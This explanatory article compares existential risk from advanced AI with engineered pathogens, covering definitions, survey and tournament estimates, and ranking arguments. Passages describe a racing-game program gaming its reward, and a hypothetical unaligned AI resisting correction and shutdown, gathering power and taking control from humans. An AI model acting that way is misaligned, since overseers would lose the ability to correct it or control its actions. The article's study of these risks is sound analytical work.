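# AI risk compared with engineered pathogens and other existential risks, and whether an oracle AI could reduce them

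## What is being compared, and the terms needed

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and engineered pathogens, which are disease-causing organisms that people have altered or designed, often rank as the greatest threats to humanity's survival this century. Both come from research with large peaceful benefits. Comparing them helps people decide how to divide limited money, talent and political attention. For example, a foundation with a fixed budget must decide how much to give to pandemic prevention and how much to AI safety, and a young scientist can seldom train in both fields.

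The decision is even harder because the two dangers may be connected. Some people who worry about AI also believe that a sufficiently capable AI could end the threat from pathogens, in which case effort spent on getting AI right would protect against both. Others expect AI to give more people the means to cause a plague. Weighing these claims requires a few terms, some of which are easily confused.

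### Existential risk, extinction and global catastrophe

The usual meaning of "existential risk" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts risks by scope (how many people they threaten), intensity (how badly each person would suffer) and probability. Car theft is a personal risk that the victim can endure, while genocide is a local risk that is terminal for its victims. Existential risks are global and terminal. Such a disaster "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

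The second half of that definition makes existential risk broader than the risk of extinction. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) describes four kinds of existential catastrophe, only one of which is early human extinction. Humanity might instead survive but stagnate permanently, for example after a collapse from which it never recovers. It might reach the highest feasible level of technology, but in a form that is irreparably flawed and produces little of value. Or it might reach that level without such flaws and be ruined afterwards. One of his examples of a flawed outcome is a rich, technologically capable world in which machines have replaced biological minds but have no conscious experience.

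A global catastrophe is less severe than an existential one. It kills a large share of humanity (10 percent is a common threshold) but leaves recovery possible. Suppose an engineered plague killed 90 percent of people. Some 800 million would remain, about as many as lived in the middle of the eighteenth century. If their descendants rebuilt what was lost, the plague would be the worst event in history but not an existential catastrophe. Now suppose AI systems gained control over the world's economies and armies, and people could no longer correct them or switch them off. If the loss of control were permanent and the systems shaped the future in ways people would have rejected, this would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died when it happened.

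It is uncertain whether the survivors of such a plague would rebuild. Bostrom thought in 2013 that civilisation might be expected to recover even from a complete collapse, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse needs to explain what would prevent recovery. His earlier paper had suggested that recovery could fail because modern industry may have used up too much of the coal, oil and ore that a primitive society could easily reach.

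How much the distinction should matter is an ethical question. Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the larger difference between peace and the first war. He saw it between the two wars, because only the second ends a history that could run for another billion years. Bostrom calculates that if a billion people were alive at any time for a billion years, and each lived about a century, there would be 10<sup>9</sup> × 10<sup>9</sup> ÷ 10<sup>2</sup> = 10<sup>16</sup> lives. Lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point (10<sup>−8</sup>) would then save 10<sup>8</sup>, or 100 million, lives in expectation.

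The sum rests on two assumptions: that lives in the far future count as much as present ones, and that their value adds up. Bostrom adopts both as a simplification, and he points out that other outlooks also give reasons to prevent extinction. One such outlook is that humanity's future is a shared project to which people owe some loyalty. But a reader who gives little weight to future lives will think a plague that kills nine people in ten nearly as bad as extinction. For that reader, pathogens that could devastate humanity without causing extinction rank much higher than they do on Parfit's view.

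Bostrom uses "probability", the last of the three dimensions, to mean the degree of belief that a reasonable person should hold on the available evidence. It cannot be calculated as a frequency, because there is no record of past human extinctions. Before the first test of an atomic bomb, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this could not have happened, but in Bostrom's sense the risk was real at the time.

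A risk estimate should therefore include the chance that the analysis behind it is wrong. Bostrom, citing work by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, argues that this chance often dominates the estimate for very unlikely disasters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analysis puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but has a one in a thousand chance of containing a fatal flaw. If the disaster would have a one in a hundred chance given such a flaw, the possibility of a flaw contributes 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the original figure.

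### State risk, step risk and hazard rate

Risks also differ in how they depend on time. A state risk builds up for as long as the world stays in some vulnerable condition. A step risk, or transition risk, arises once, when the world passes from one condition to another. *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives asteroids as an example of a state risk. Unless someone learns to deflect them, the chance that an asteroid of a given size strikes by 2030 is higher than the chance that it strikes by 2029. The creation of superintelligent AI is perhaps the clearest step risk, because the danger starts when the transition starts and its total size does not generally depend on how long the transition takes.

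There is always a reason to act soon on a state risk, because each year of delay adds to the total. For a step risk, the best timing depends entirely on what would make the transition safer, so there is no general reason to hurry or to wait.

A hazard rate is the chance per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the rate *h* is constant, the chance of catastrophe within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Ord estimates the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 per century, which converts to 1 − (29/30)<sup>1/100</sup>, or about 0.034 percent a year. The rate for asteroids comes from observation. Bostrom cites an estimate of one collision every half a million years with a body at least a kilometre wide, which is 0.0002 percent a year or 1 in 5,000 per century. Most such bodies would probably be too small to cause extinction.

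A constant annual rate can badly misrepresent a step risk. If a 10 percent chance of disaster falls entirely within a five-year transition, averaging it over a century gives about 0.1 percent a year. The actual risk is about 2 percent a year during the transition and zero in every other year.

Engineered pathogens are hard to classify as either a state risk or a step risk. The EA Forum entry associates state risks with nature and step risks with human activity, and infers that most of the danger lies in transitions because human-made risk is much larger. Nuclear arsenals are an obvious exception, because they are human-made but dangerous for every year that they exist. Pathogens seem to be another. Bostrom's 2013 paper considers a technology that gives many people immense destructive power, with no effective defence and no way to restrict access. He argues that civilisation could not last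 under those conditions, since any sufficiently large population contains somebody who will use whatever power is available. Such a danger begins with a discovery, which is a step, but then accumulates like a state risk until defences catch up.

### The technologies

Synthetic biology is the design and construction of new biological parts and organisms, or the redesign of existing ones. It could lead to vaccines, medicines and new materials, but some of the same knowledge could help someone make a disease more harmful. Bostrom observed in 2002 that genetic medicine would bring better cures, but that there was no guarantee defence would keep pace with offence.

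Bostrom, quoted in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), defines superintelligence as a system that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", so a program that beats every human at chess but can do nothing else does not qualify. Researchers disagree about when anyone will build a superintelligence, and some doubt that present methods will produce one.

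Alignment means making an AI's goals and conduct match what its developers, or humanity at large, intend. This is difficult even in small systems. Brookings describes a computer racing game in which developers trained a program to collect as many points as possible, expecting this to teach it to win. Instead, the program learned to go round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. The same kind of mistake could be impossible to correct in a system able to outmanoeuvre its makers.

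Most discussion of these dangers is about agents, AIs that pursue goals by planning and acting in the world over many steps. An oracle AI is one that affects the world only through its answers to questions.

### How the question arose

Bostrom's 2002 paper listed eleven ways in which intelligent life on Earth might end suddenly, roughly in order of probability. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, followed by nuclear war and the possibility that the world is a computer simulation that someone shuts down. Badly programmed superintelligence was fourth and a genetically engineered biological agent fifth. Bostrom offered this order tentatively, as a basis for discussion. The paper also lists superintelligence, but not engineered pathogens, among the ways civilisation could continue but realise only a small part of its potential.

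In the same paper, Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protection comes first. He counted superintelligence among the technologies worth hastening because it would help reduce other risks. He wrote that it "could advise us on policy", a role that something close to an oracle AI could fill.

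Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in California, wrote *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008) for a volume on global catastrophic risks that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. In the draft, dated August 2006, Yudkowsky argued that people underestimate what intelligence can do, so they overlook a threat and may also overlook what could be the best hope of surviving the other threats.

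Yudkowsky also identified a gap in much of the reasoning on both sides. Some people argue that nobody should build a powerful AI because it could wipe out humanity, while others argue that somebody should because it could develop medicines that save millions of lives. Both arguments go from what the system could do to what it would do without considering its motives. The same criticism applies to the hope that AI will deal with engineered pathogens, since the ability to design a defence does not by itself give a system any tendency to provide one. Building a system that works as its designers planned is not enough either, because they may have planned the wrong thing. Yudkowsky called this philosophical failure and distinguished it from technical failure, in which the AI does not work as its designers believe it does.

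Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses the subject at length, and the EA Forum entry credits it with the distinction between state and step risks. By then he seems to have become less keen on haste. According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 27*, he thought the state risks of waiting were low compared with the step risk from AI itself, and so considered rapid progress in computer hardware broadly undesirable.

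The comparison reached a wide public on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), it called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority", alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. The announcement *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs Top Academics* names among the signatories the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, its director, Dan Hendrycks, said that the public had paid no attention to pandemics until COVID-19 arrived, and that it was not too early to build institutions for AI.

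The signatories put AI in the same class as pandemics without saying which deserved more effort, and "pandemics" covers natural outbreaks as well as engineered ones. Not everyone agreed with that grouping. The Brookings commentary of July 2025 said policymakers and researchers should spend most of their time on more urgent harms from AI and leave extinction for later. It relied heavily on the claim that AI progress had slowed, which later systems have not supported. Its point about limited resources does not depend on that claim.

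Anyone dividing a budget between the two causes therefore has to answer three questions. Which danger is larger, and which would come sooner? Does AI, on balance, reduce the other risks or increase them? If it can reduce them, does that require an agent that acts in the world, or would a system that only answers questions be enough?

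## What surveys and forecasters say about the size of each risk

Few sources give estimates for both AI and engineered pathogens. The main ones are a 2008 survey of conference participants, a table in *The Precipice* (2020) by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a 2022 forecasting tournament. All of them rate AI as the more likely cause of extinction or existential catastrophe, but their estimates of the size of each risk differ widely. Ord's figure for engineered pathogens is more than 300 times the median that the tournament's generalist forecasters gave for extinction.

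### Where the estimates come from

The 2008 figures come from an informal questionnaire at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford. Participants gave their best guess at the chance that various disasters would kill at least a million people, kill at least a billion people, or cause human extinction before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the median answers. For extinction, the median was 5 percent for superintelligent AI and 2 percent for the worst engineered pandemic. For at least a billion deaths, it was 5 percent for AI and 10 percent for the pandemic. For at least a million deaths, it was 10 percent for AI and 30 percent for the pandemic.

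The AI median is the same for a billion deaths as for extinction. Respondents seem to have thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would go on to kill everyone, whereas a pandemic on that scale would usually leave survivors. The wording also differed slightly, since the AI question covered all deaths from AI and the pandemic question covered only the single worst outbreak. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, which could have raised the medians if some people skipped a question because they thought the risk was zero. Respondents also put molecular nanotechnology weapons level with AI, at 5 percent. Twelve years later, Ord gave 1 in 50 to a group of risks that included nanotechnology.

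Ord's table gives his own best guesses at the chance of existential catastrophe within a hundred years. He put unaligned AI at 1 in 10, engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each, and all risks together at 1 in 6. He rated natural risks much lower, with natural pandemics at 1 in 10,000 and asteroids and comets at 1 in a million. Ord meant the figures to show the right order of magnitude, and wrote that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". Within that range, AI could be as low as 1 in 30 and engineered pandemics as high as 1 in 10, which would reverse their ranking. Aird (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, found even a factor of three surprisingly confident for such a subject, and thought uncertainty of whole orders of magnitude might still be appropriate.

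In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord reviewed four of the largest risks. He gave no new numbers, because none had changed much, but said which way they had moved. Climate risk had fallen because the world was no longer on the worst emissions path and scientists had narrowed the range of warming expected from a given amount of carbon. Nuclear risk had risen after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, with the last major arms treaty between the United States and Russia due to expire and funding for arms control work collapsing.

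Ord saw "no clear direction" in the risk from pandemics or AI. COVID-19 had exposed weak institutions, but it had also shown that vaccines could be ready within a year. On AI, he took some comfort from the shift from game-playing agents to language models, which were not inherently agents and had been trained on a great deal of text about human values, but he worried about the race between the largest technology companies. Companies have since built agents out of language models, as Ord expected they could, which weakens part of his reason for comfort.

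The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies methods of prediction, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters". Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on political and economic questions with near deadlines. Participants first forecast alone and wrote down their reasons, then argued in teams and revised their forecasts, with prizes for good arguments. Because nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward it, participants also predicted how the other experts and superforecasters would answer the distant questions, and earned more the closer they came. FRI calls this reciprocal scoring.

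The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in world population below 5,000. Participants debated the risk of AI causing either outcome, but not the risk from pathogens. According to Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the organisers feared that written arguments about pathogens might spread dangerous ideas. Participants answered the pathogen questions without giving reasons, in one survey before the tournament and another after it. Fourteen biorisk experts completed the first survey and seven completed the second. The expert medians for pathogens come from those seven, while the medians for AI come from about thirty AI specialists.

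### The figures side by side

All figures in the table are percentages, and a dash means there is no comparable figure. The tournament's medians for AI, nuclear war and non-human causes come from Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI results with FRI. The medians for pathogens come from Williams. The specialists' figure for nuclear war comes from a reader's comment on FRI's announcement of the results.

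| Estimate | AI | Engineered pathogens | Nuclear war | Climate change | Natural pandemics | Non-human causes such as asteroids | AI ÷ engineered pathogens (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom: extinction by 2100 | 5 | 2 | 1 | – | 0.05 | – | 2.5 |
| Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 | 10 | 3.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 3 |
| Tournament superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.074 | – | 0.0018 | 0.0043 | 38 |
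| Tournament specialists: extinction by 2100 | 3 | 1 | 0.55 | – | 0.01 | – | 3 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom: a billion dead by 2100 | 5 | 10 | 10 | – | 5 | – | 0.5 |
| Tournament superforecasters: catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13 | 0.8 | 4 | – | 1 | 0.05 | 2.7 |
| Tournament specialists: catastrophe by 2100 | 12 | 3 | – | – | 0.85 | – | 4 |

AI ranks above engineered pathogens in every row on extinction or existential catastrophe. People who reject Ord's risk levels also rank AI higher. James Fodor, a critic of Ord's reasoning, put the risk over a century at 0.05 percent for AI and 0.0002 percent for engineered pandemics, a ratio of 250, according to Aird's database of published estimates (2020). On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, older figures for near-extinction disasters were 1.9 percent for AI and 0.17 percent for pathogens.

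The estimates themselves differ widely, especially for engineered pathogens. Ord's estimate is 26 times the superforecasters' for AI and 330 times theirs for engineered pathogens. Fodor's estimate for pathogens is lower still, at less than one ten-thousandth of Ord's. Aird's database also includes a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who put the risk of existential catastrophe from biowarfare or bioterrorism at 0.00019 percent a year. Over a century this comes to about 0.02 percent, close to the superforecasters' figure and far below Ord's. For AI, a 2015 report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong gave only a range of 0 to 10 percent.

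Even the ranking of the risks is less secure for global catastrophes short of extinction. The 2008 respondents thought an engineered pandemic twice as likely as AI to kill a billion people, then about 15 percent of humanity. By 2022 both of the tournament's groups put AI ahead of engineered pandemics. But the superforecasters put nuclear war well ahead of AI, and their medians for engineered and natural pathogens add up to 1.8 percent, close to their 2.13 percent for AI. Anyone who does not share Parfit's view of extinction therefore has less reason to put AI first on these figures. Still, when FRI asked the superforecasters how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, they gave AI the largest share.

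Much of the disagreement about engineered pathogens is over whether a catastrophe would lead to extinction. The specialists' median probability of a catastrophe is about four times the superforecasters', but their median for extinction is a hundred times higher. Dividing each group's extinction figure by its catastrophe figure gives a rough estimate of how likely its members thought a plague that killed a tenth of humanity was to kill nearly everyone. The result is about 1 in 3 for the specialists and 1 in 80 for the superforecasters. For AI, the same division gives 1 in 4 for the specialists and 1 in 6 for the superforecasters, so the groups hardly differ on this point. These are ratios of medians, so they may not match any individual's views.

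The groups' more detailed forecasts do not explain the gap. Williams reports that the specialists expected about 3.4 biological attacks with at least 1,000 deaths by 2050, while the superforecasters expected 2. For attacks with more than 100,000 deaths, the specialists' median was zero and the superforecasters' was slightly above zero. Yet the specialists put a 3 percent chance on an engineered pathogen killing hundreds of millions by 2100. They may have expected the danger to grow steeply after 2050. Williams suggests that one or both groups failed to connect their overall estimates with the specific ways a disaster could happen, or that the specialists had other scenarios in mind, such as an AI releasing a pathogen on purpose.

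Williams also says that every group in the tournament ranked biological risk below both AI and nuclear war. This matches the superforecasters' medians but seems inconsistent with the specialists' extinction estimates of 1 percent for engineered pathogens and 0.55 percent for nuclear war.

### Why the numbers resist comparison

Ord's figures are for existential catastrophe in the broad sense, while the specialists' figures of 3 percent for AI and 1 percent for engineered pathogens cover only extinction. Both Ord and the specialists put the risk from AI at about three times the risk from engineered pathogens, but because their estimates are for different events, the match may be a coincidence.

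It is also unclear what Ord's figure for "unaligned AI" includes. Aird lists several possibilities, including an AI that pursues goals its operators never gave it, one that faithfully serves a malicious owner, and one that tries to do as it is told but makes a catastrophic mistake. If Ord had only the first in mind, his total for AI should be higher than 1 in 10. The line between AI risk and biological risk is unclear as well. Hadshar reports that some teams in the tournament named bioweapons as one way an AI might cause extinction. A plague that an AI designed and released could therefore count as an AI disaster, a biological disaster or both.

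The different end dates matter much less. Ord's estimates cover a hundred years and the tournament's cover about 78. If the yearly risk is constant, a 10 percent risk over a hundred years becomes 7.9 percent over 78, a small difference compared with the gaps in the table.

A harder problem is that forecasters gave all-things-considered estimates, which included their guesses about what governments and companies would do about each danger. Williams counts this as a limitation of the tournament and suggests that future forecasts be conditional on particular policies. A low figure for pathogens might mean that the danger is slight or that the forecaster expects good vaccines and surveillance. If a government cut vaccine spending because of the low figure, the figure would no longer apply.

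The estimates are also not independent of one another. Aird warned that many of the people in his database had probably seen each other's figures or discussed the subject at length. He also worried that readers would start from Ord's numbers and adjust too little. Ord's book came out two years before the tournament, and by then anyone working on existential risk probably knew its table. Agreement on the ranking is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the sources were independent.

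The choice of respondents skews the results in the same direction. FRI recruited some of its experts through organisations that work on existential risk and through the online forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. According to comments on FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Eight of the fourteen biorisk experts were graduate students. In reply to a reader's question, Williams said the group was probably more worried than the people at a typical conference on global health security. It is unknown how much lower a representative sample's estimates would be, and it is unclear which population the sample should represent.

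People also find it hard to express very small probabilities. When FRI put the extinction questions to members of the public, one reader of the results pointed out that estimates given as odds, such as 1 in 10,000, were about a million times lower than estimates given as percentages. An FRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, thought the effect would be smaller in the tournament, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but it was a guess, and the reader replied that even a much smaller effect could shift the medians by orders of magnitude. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano acknowledged the same difficulty when he estimated that a failure of alignment takes away about 10 percent of the future's value, saying "If you asked me a second time you'll get all different numbers".

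Forecasters normally correct such errors with practice. Weather forecasters learn within a day whether it rained, but no one gets such feedback on extinction. A few months before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that the usual format of forecasting contests suits existential risk poorly, because results come slowly and good short-term stand-ins for distant outcomes are hard to find. Karger and Tetlock later wrote up the tournament.

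The ratio of AI risk to pathogen risk avoids some of these problems. FRI found that participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks, so part of the variation in estimates seems to reflect how alarmed or calm people are in general. Dividing one estimate by the other removes some of that variation if the same person gave both. The specialists' rows don't meet this condition, because AI specialists estimated the AI risk and biorisk specialists estimated the pathogen risk. A ratio of 3 in those rows may only mean that specialists in each field are worried about their own subject, and that the AI specialists are somewhat more worried.

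### How far debate and events moved the figures

Experts and superforecasters did not converge, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, although the organisers had hoped they would by combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill in prediction. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views, despite rewards for sharing the best arguments. They think this would be puzzling if participants had adjusted their beliefs to fit the evidence, but makes more sense if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when no result can embarrass them for decades. In line with this, the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years,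 and they overestimated how worried other participants were.

Several participants who commented on the results blamed the format. They described slow exchanges of written notes with people they hardly knew, and one wished the teams had talked by voice. A better format might have led participants to change their estimates more.

Superforecasters and experts disagreed more about engineered pathogens after the tournament than before it. The superforecasters' median estimate of the risk of extinction from an engineered pathogen fell by about a factor of ten between the two surveys, while the experts' rose slightly. Williams found the same pattern among those who had answered both surveys, so dropouts do not explain it. Participants had not debated this question, so the shift must have come from discussing related ones or from further thought.

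Most of the disagreement between superforecasters and AI specialists was about what advanced AI would do, rather than whether it would arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) later asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070, meaning AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour entirely. Among the superforecasters who answered, the median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent. Among the AI specialists it rose from 2 to 6 percent, which was still six times the superforecasters' figure. FRI's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later project on AI risk alone, with 22 people from opposite ends of the debate. The concerned participants put existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent.

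Reciprocal scoring, which rates people on how well they predict others' answers, may be only weak evidence for the sceptics' view. In both groups, the people who scored best gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088 percent, and the top fifth of AI specialists, only five people, put it at 0.24 percent. But Hadshar points out that the superforecasters owed their advantage to predicting other superforecasters. They are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with one another, so their high scores may reflect familiarity with each other's views more than forecasting skill.

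Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 short-run ones had answers by mid-2025, and the forecasts on AI did badly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with the outcomes. Language models scored much higher than most participants had expected on three standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The superforecasters had given that a 2.3 percent chance and the experts 8.6 percent. Across these four results, the superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7 percent to what happened, and the experts 24.6 percent.

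The results give some reason to put less weight on the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk, because a forecaster who expects slow progress will also expect less danger from AI before 2100. But the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and both overestimated progress in climate technology. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-run questions and their estimates of long-run risk. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Such rules do well on slow-moving quantities and rare events that never happen, but that success gives little guidance on an unprecedented disaster.

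Even waiting until the end of the century would do little to show whether the AI specialists' 3 percent or the superforecasters' 0.38 percent was the better estimate of the risk of extinction from AI. Humanity's chance of avoiding that extinction is 97 percent under the first estimate and 99.62 percent under the second. If humanity survives, someone who began by thinking the two estimates equally credible would have reason to favour the lower one by only about 51 to 49.

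The Forecasting Research Institute's newer surveys of AI experts therefore cover nearer-term events. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* presents a survey from May and June 2026 in which both experts and superforecasters thought a major AI-driven harm event more likely than not by 2050. Such an event is less severe than extinction, and the survey covers only AI, so the results do not change the comparison with engineered pathogens.

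## Why AI is usually ranked above engineered pathogens, and the objections

The median survey estimates put AI ahead of engineered pathogens, and people who accept this ranking usually give two reasons. A plague would probably leave survivors, while a hostile superintelligence might not. AI could also take control of the future from humans without killing anyone, which a disease cannot do. Ryan Carey added an argument on the Effective Altruism Forum about the size of the gap. These arguments all assume that advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe, which many people doubt.

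### The basic case against AI, and Fodor's doubts

Ord argues that humans dominate other species because of their intelligence, creativity and language, and their unusual ability to cooperate. If researchers build an AI that surpasses people in almost every domain, humanity loses its mental advantage. Ord thinks humanity should then expect to lose control as well, unless it has a very good plan for keeping it.

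Such a plan is hard to make because nobody knows how to give a machine human values reliably. If an AI's goals differ from what its developers wanted, and it is capable enough to notice, it has no reason to accept a correction, because a corrected version would stop pursuing its present goals. It would try to avoid shutdown for the same reason. It would also try to acquire money, computing power and influence, because these help with almost any goal. It could treat people as an obstacle without being hostile to them.

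Fodor reached his much lower estimate by breaking the case into four steps. He gave a 50 percent chance that someone will build an AI better than humans at essentially everything within a century. He gave 10 percent to each of the other three steps: that the AI can gain dominance, that it has a reason to, and that the result is extinction or lasting subjection. Multiplying the four gives 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0005, or 0.05 percent.

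Fodor's doubts about the first step have held up least well. He argued that deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, was tied to single tasks and generalised badly, and today's language models handle many kinds of task. But even if such an AI were certain to arrive, his estimate would only double, to 0.1 percent. For it to reach Ord's 10 percent with the first step left at 50 percent, each of the other three would have to be nearly 60 percent.

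On the second step, Fodor points out that human intelligence has hardly changed in 10,000 years, while human power has grown enormously because people learned to cooperate in larger groups and build on earlier discoveries. Stalin and Genghis Khan rose by taking over existing organisations and winning followers, not by being the greatest minds of their time, and Fodor doubts that a machine without a body could inspire the same loyalty or fear. This is a good objection to the idea that intelligence alone brings power, but it has less force against an AI that many organisations already depend on. Software can be copied, so one system could run as a large workforce with shared knowledge and aims, and it would need few loyal followers if people had already given it control of their factories, payments and weapons.

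Fodor also thinks Ord has one kind of AI in mind, a system that maximises a reward. People often settle for what is good enough, follow habits or avoid risks, and an AI might do the same. A computer simulation of a human brain might learn values much as children do. An AI that settled for good enough would have less reason to seize power. But customers want systems that keep working at hard tasks until they succeed, which gives those systems some reason to get round whatever stands in their way, including people. Much of the disagreement about AI risk depends on how far developers can combine persistence with a willingness to accept correction, which is still an open question.

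Multiplying the probabilities of a chain of steps can also make a danger look smaller than it is, because it leaves out routes that skip a step. For instance, governments and companies might gradually hand decisions over to AI without any AI trying to take them.

### Mass death and extinction

*Extinction of the human species* points out that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to reach virtually everyone, in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. Fodor assumes that the smallest population that could recover is about 7,000 people, so a plague would have to kill more than 99.9999 percent of humanity, directly or through the disorder that followed.

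Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, give several reasons to doubt that a disease could cause human extinction. It would have to reach remote communities, overcome rare genetic resistance and outpace every treatment. Evolution may also limit the danger, since the deadliest diseases often spread less well. They mention only one mammal species known to have died out from disease, a rat on Christmas Island. As a reason for caution, they note that when European diseases reached North America, some peoples lost more than 90 percent of their population, and one lost 98 percent.

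A superintelligence that wanted everyone dead could search for survivors, learn from a failed attempt and stop people from rebuilding, whereas a pathogen cannot plan. One objection is that the people who released the pathogen can plan and might try again. But they would be living through the same disaster as everyone else, without the suppliers and institutions their work depended on.

It is less clear why a superintelligence would pursue a few thousand people who posed no threat to it. It might kill them without aiming to, as people wipe out animals by clearing forest for farmland. Or it might leave them alone, and humanity would survive but have no say in its future, which would still be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense.

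Whether a plague that left millions alive would be an existential catastrophe depends on whether civilisation could recover. Fodor notes that civilisation continued in Europe after the Black Death killed up to half the population in parts of it, and in Mesoamerica after the region lost up to 90 percent of its population following the Spanish conquest. These cases are encouraging, but neither disaster was global, so survivors could draw on people and goods from unaffected regions, which would not exist after a worldwide collapse.

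### Losing control without mass death

Ord's figure for AI also covers a permanent loss of control. He imagines a machine taking over, after which humanity's future depends on how a small number of people set it up. That future could be good, mediocre or terrible.

Fodor replies that a bad outcome would not necessarily be permanent and could improve. People have adopted an enormous range of values and ways of living within the limits set by evolution, and a superintelligent agent might likewise develop goals different from those its designers gave it. This possibility makes permanent disaster less certain, but it gives people no way to bring about the improvement. Changes in human aims, for example, have not returned control of the planet to any other species.

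The broader definition also adds to the risk from pathogens. Holm (2017), in *The Bioethicist Who Cried "Synthetic Biology"*, expects that a biological attack killing a million people would bring regulation and surveillance on a scale that would dwarf the "War on Terror". If these powers led to a permanent worldwide tyranny, an attack far too small to threaten extinction would have led to an existential catastrophe. This route requires several more things to go wrong than an AI takeover does, because people would have to establish the tyranny and make it permanent after the attack.

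In any case, the ranking does not depend on the broader definition, since the tournament's participants also put AI first for extinction alone.

### Carey's argument from accidents

Carey's argument begins with the observation that very few people want to kill everyone. Most AI risk should therefore come from accidents, in which an AI does something that its developers never intended. Engineered pathogens are different, because an accidental outbreak would be very unlikely to kill everyone, and so most of the extinction risk should come from deliberate use. But if few people want that outcome, the deliberate risk should be small as well. Carey states three premises:

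1. An accidental biological catastrophe is much less likely than a deliberate one.
2. A deliberate AI catastrophe is at least as likely as a deliberate biological one.
3. More than 90 percent of the existential risk from AI comes from accidents.

Let *A* be the total risk from AI and *B* the total risk from biotechnology, and let the subscripts *a* and *d* mark the accidental and deliberate parts of each. By the third premise, *A*<sub>d</sub> is less than a tenth of *A*, so *A* > 10*A*<sub>d</sub>. By the second, *A*<sub>d</sub> ≥ *B*<sub>d</sub>, so *A* > 10*B*<sub>d</sub>. By the first, *B*<sub>a</sub> is small enough to ignore, so *B* ≈ *B*<sub>d</sub> and *A* is more than about ten times *B*. By Ord's estimates, *A* is only three times *B*.

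The conclusion follows, but the multiple is sensitive to the premises. Write *s* for the accidental share of AI risk, *k* for *A*<sub>d</sub> ÷ *B*<sub>d</sub>, and *e* for *B*<sub>a</sub> ÷ *B*<sub>d</sub>. Then

*A* ÷ *B* = *k* ÷ [(1 − *s*)(1 + *e*)].

The figures below are invented to show the effect of changing each assumption.

| Assumption | *s* | *k* | *e* | AI risk ÷ biological risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
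| At the limits of Carey's premises | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Biological accidents as likely as deliberate catastrophes | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Deliberate AI catastrophe a third as likely as a biological one | 0.9 | 1/3 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Half of AI risk accidental | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| All three changes together | 0.5 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.33 |

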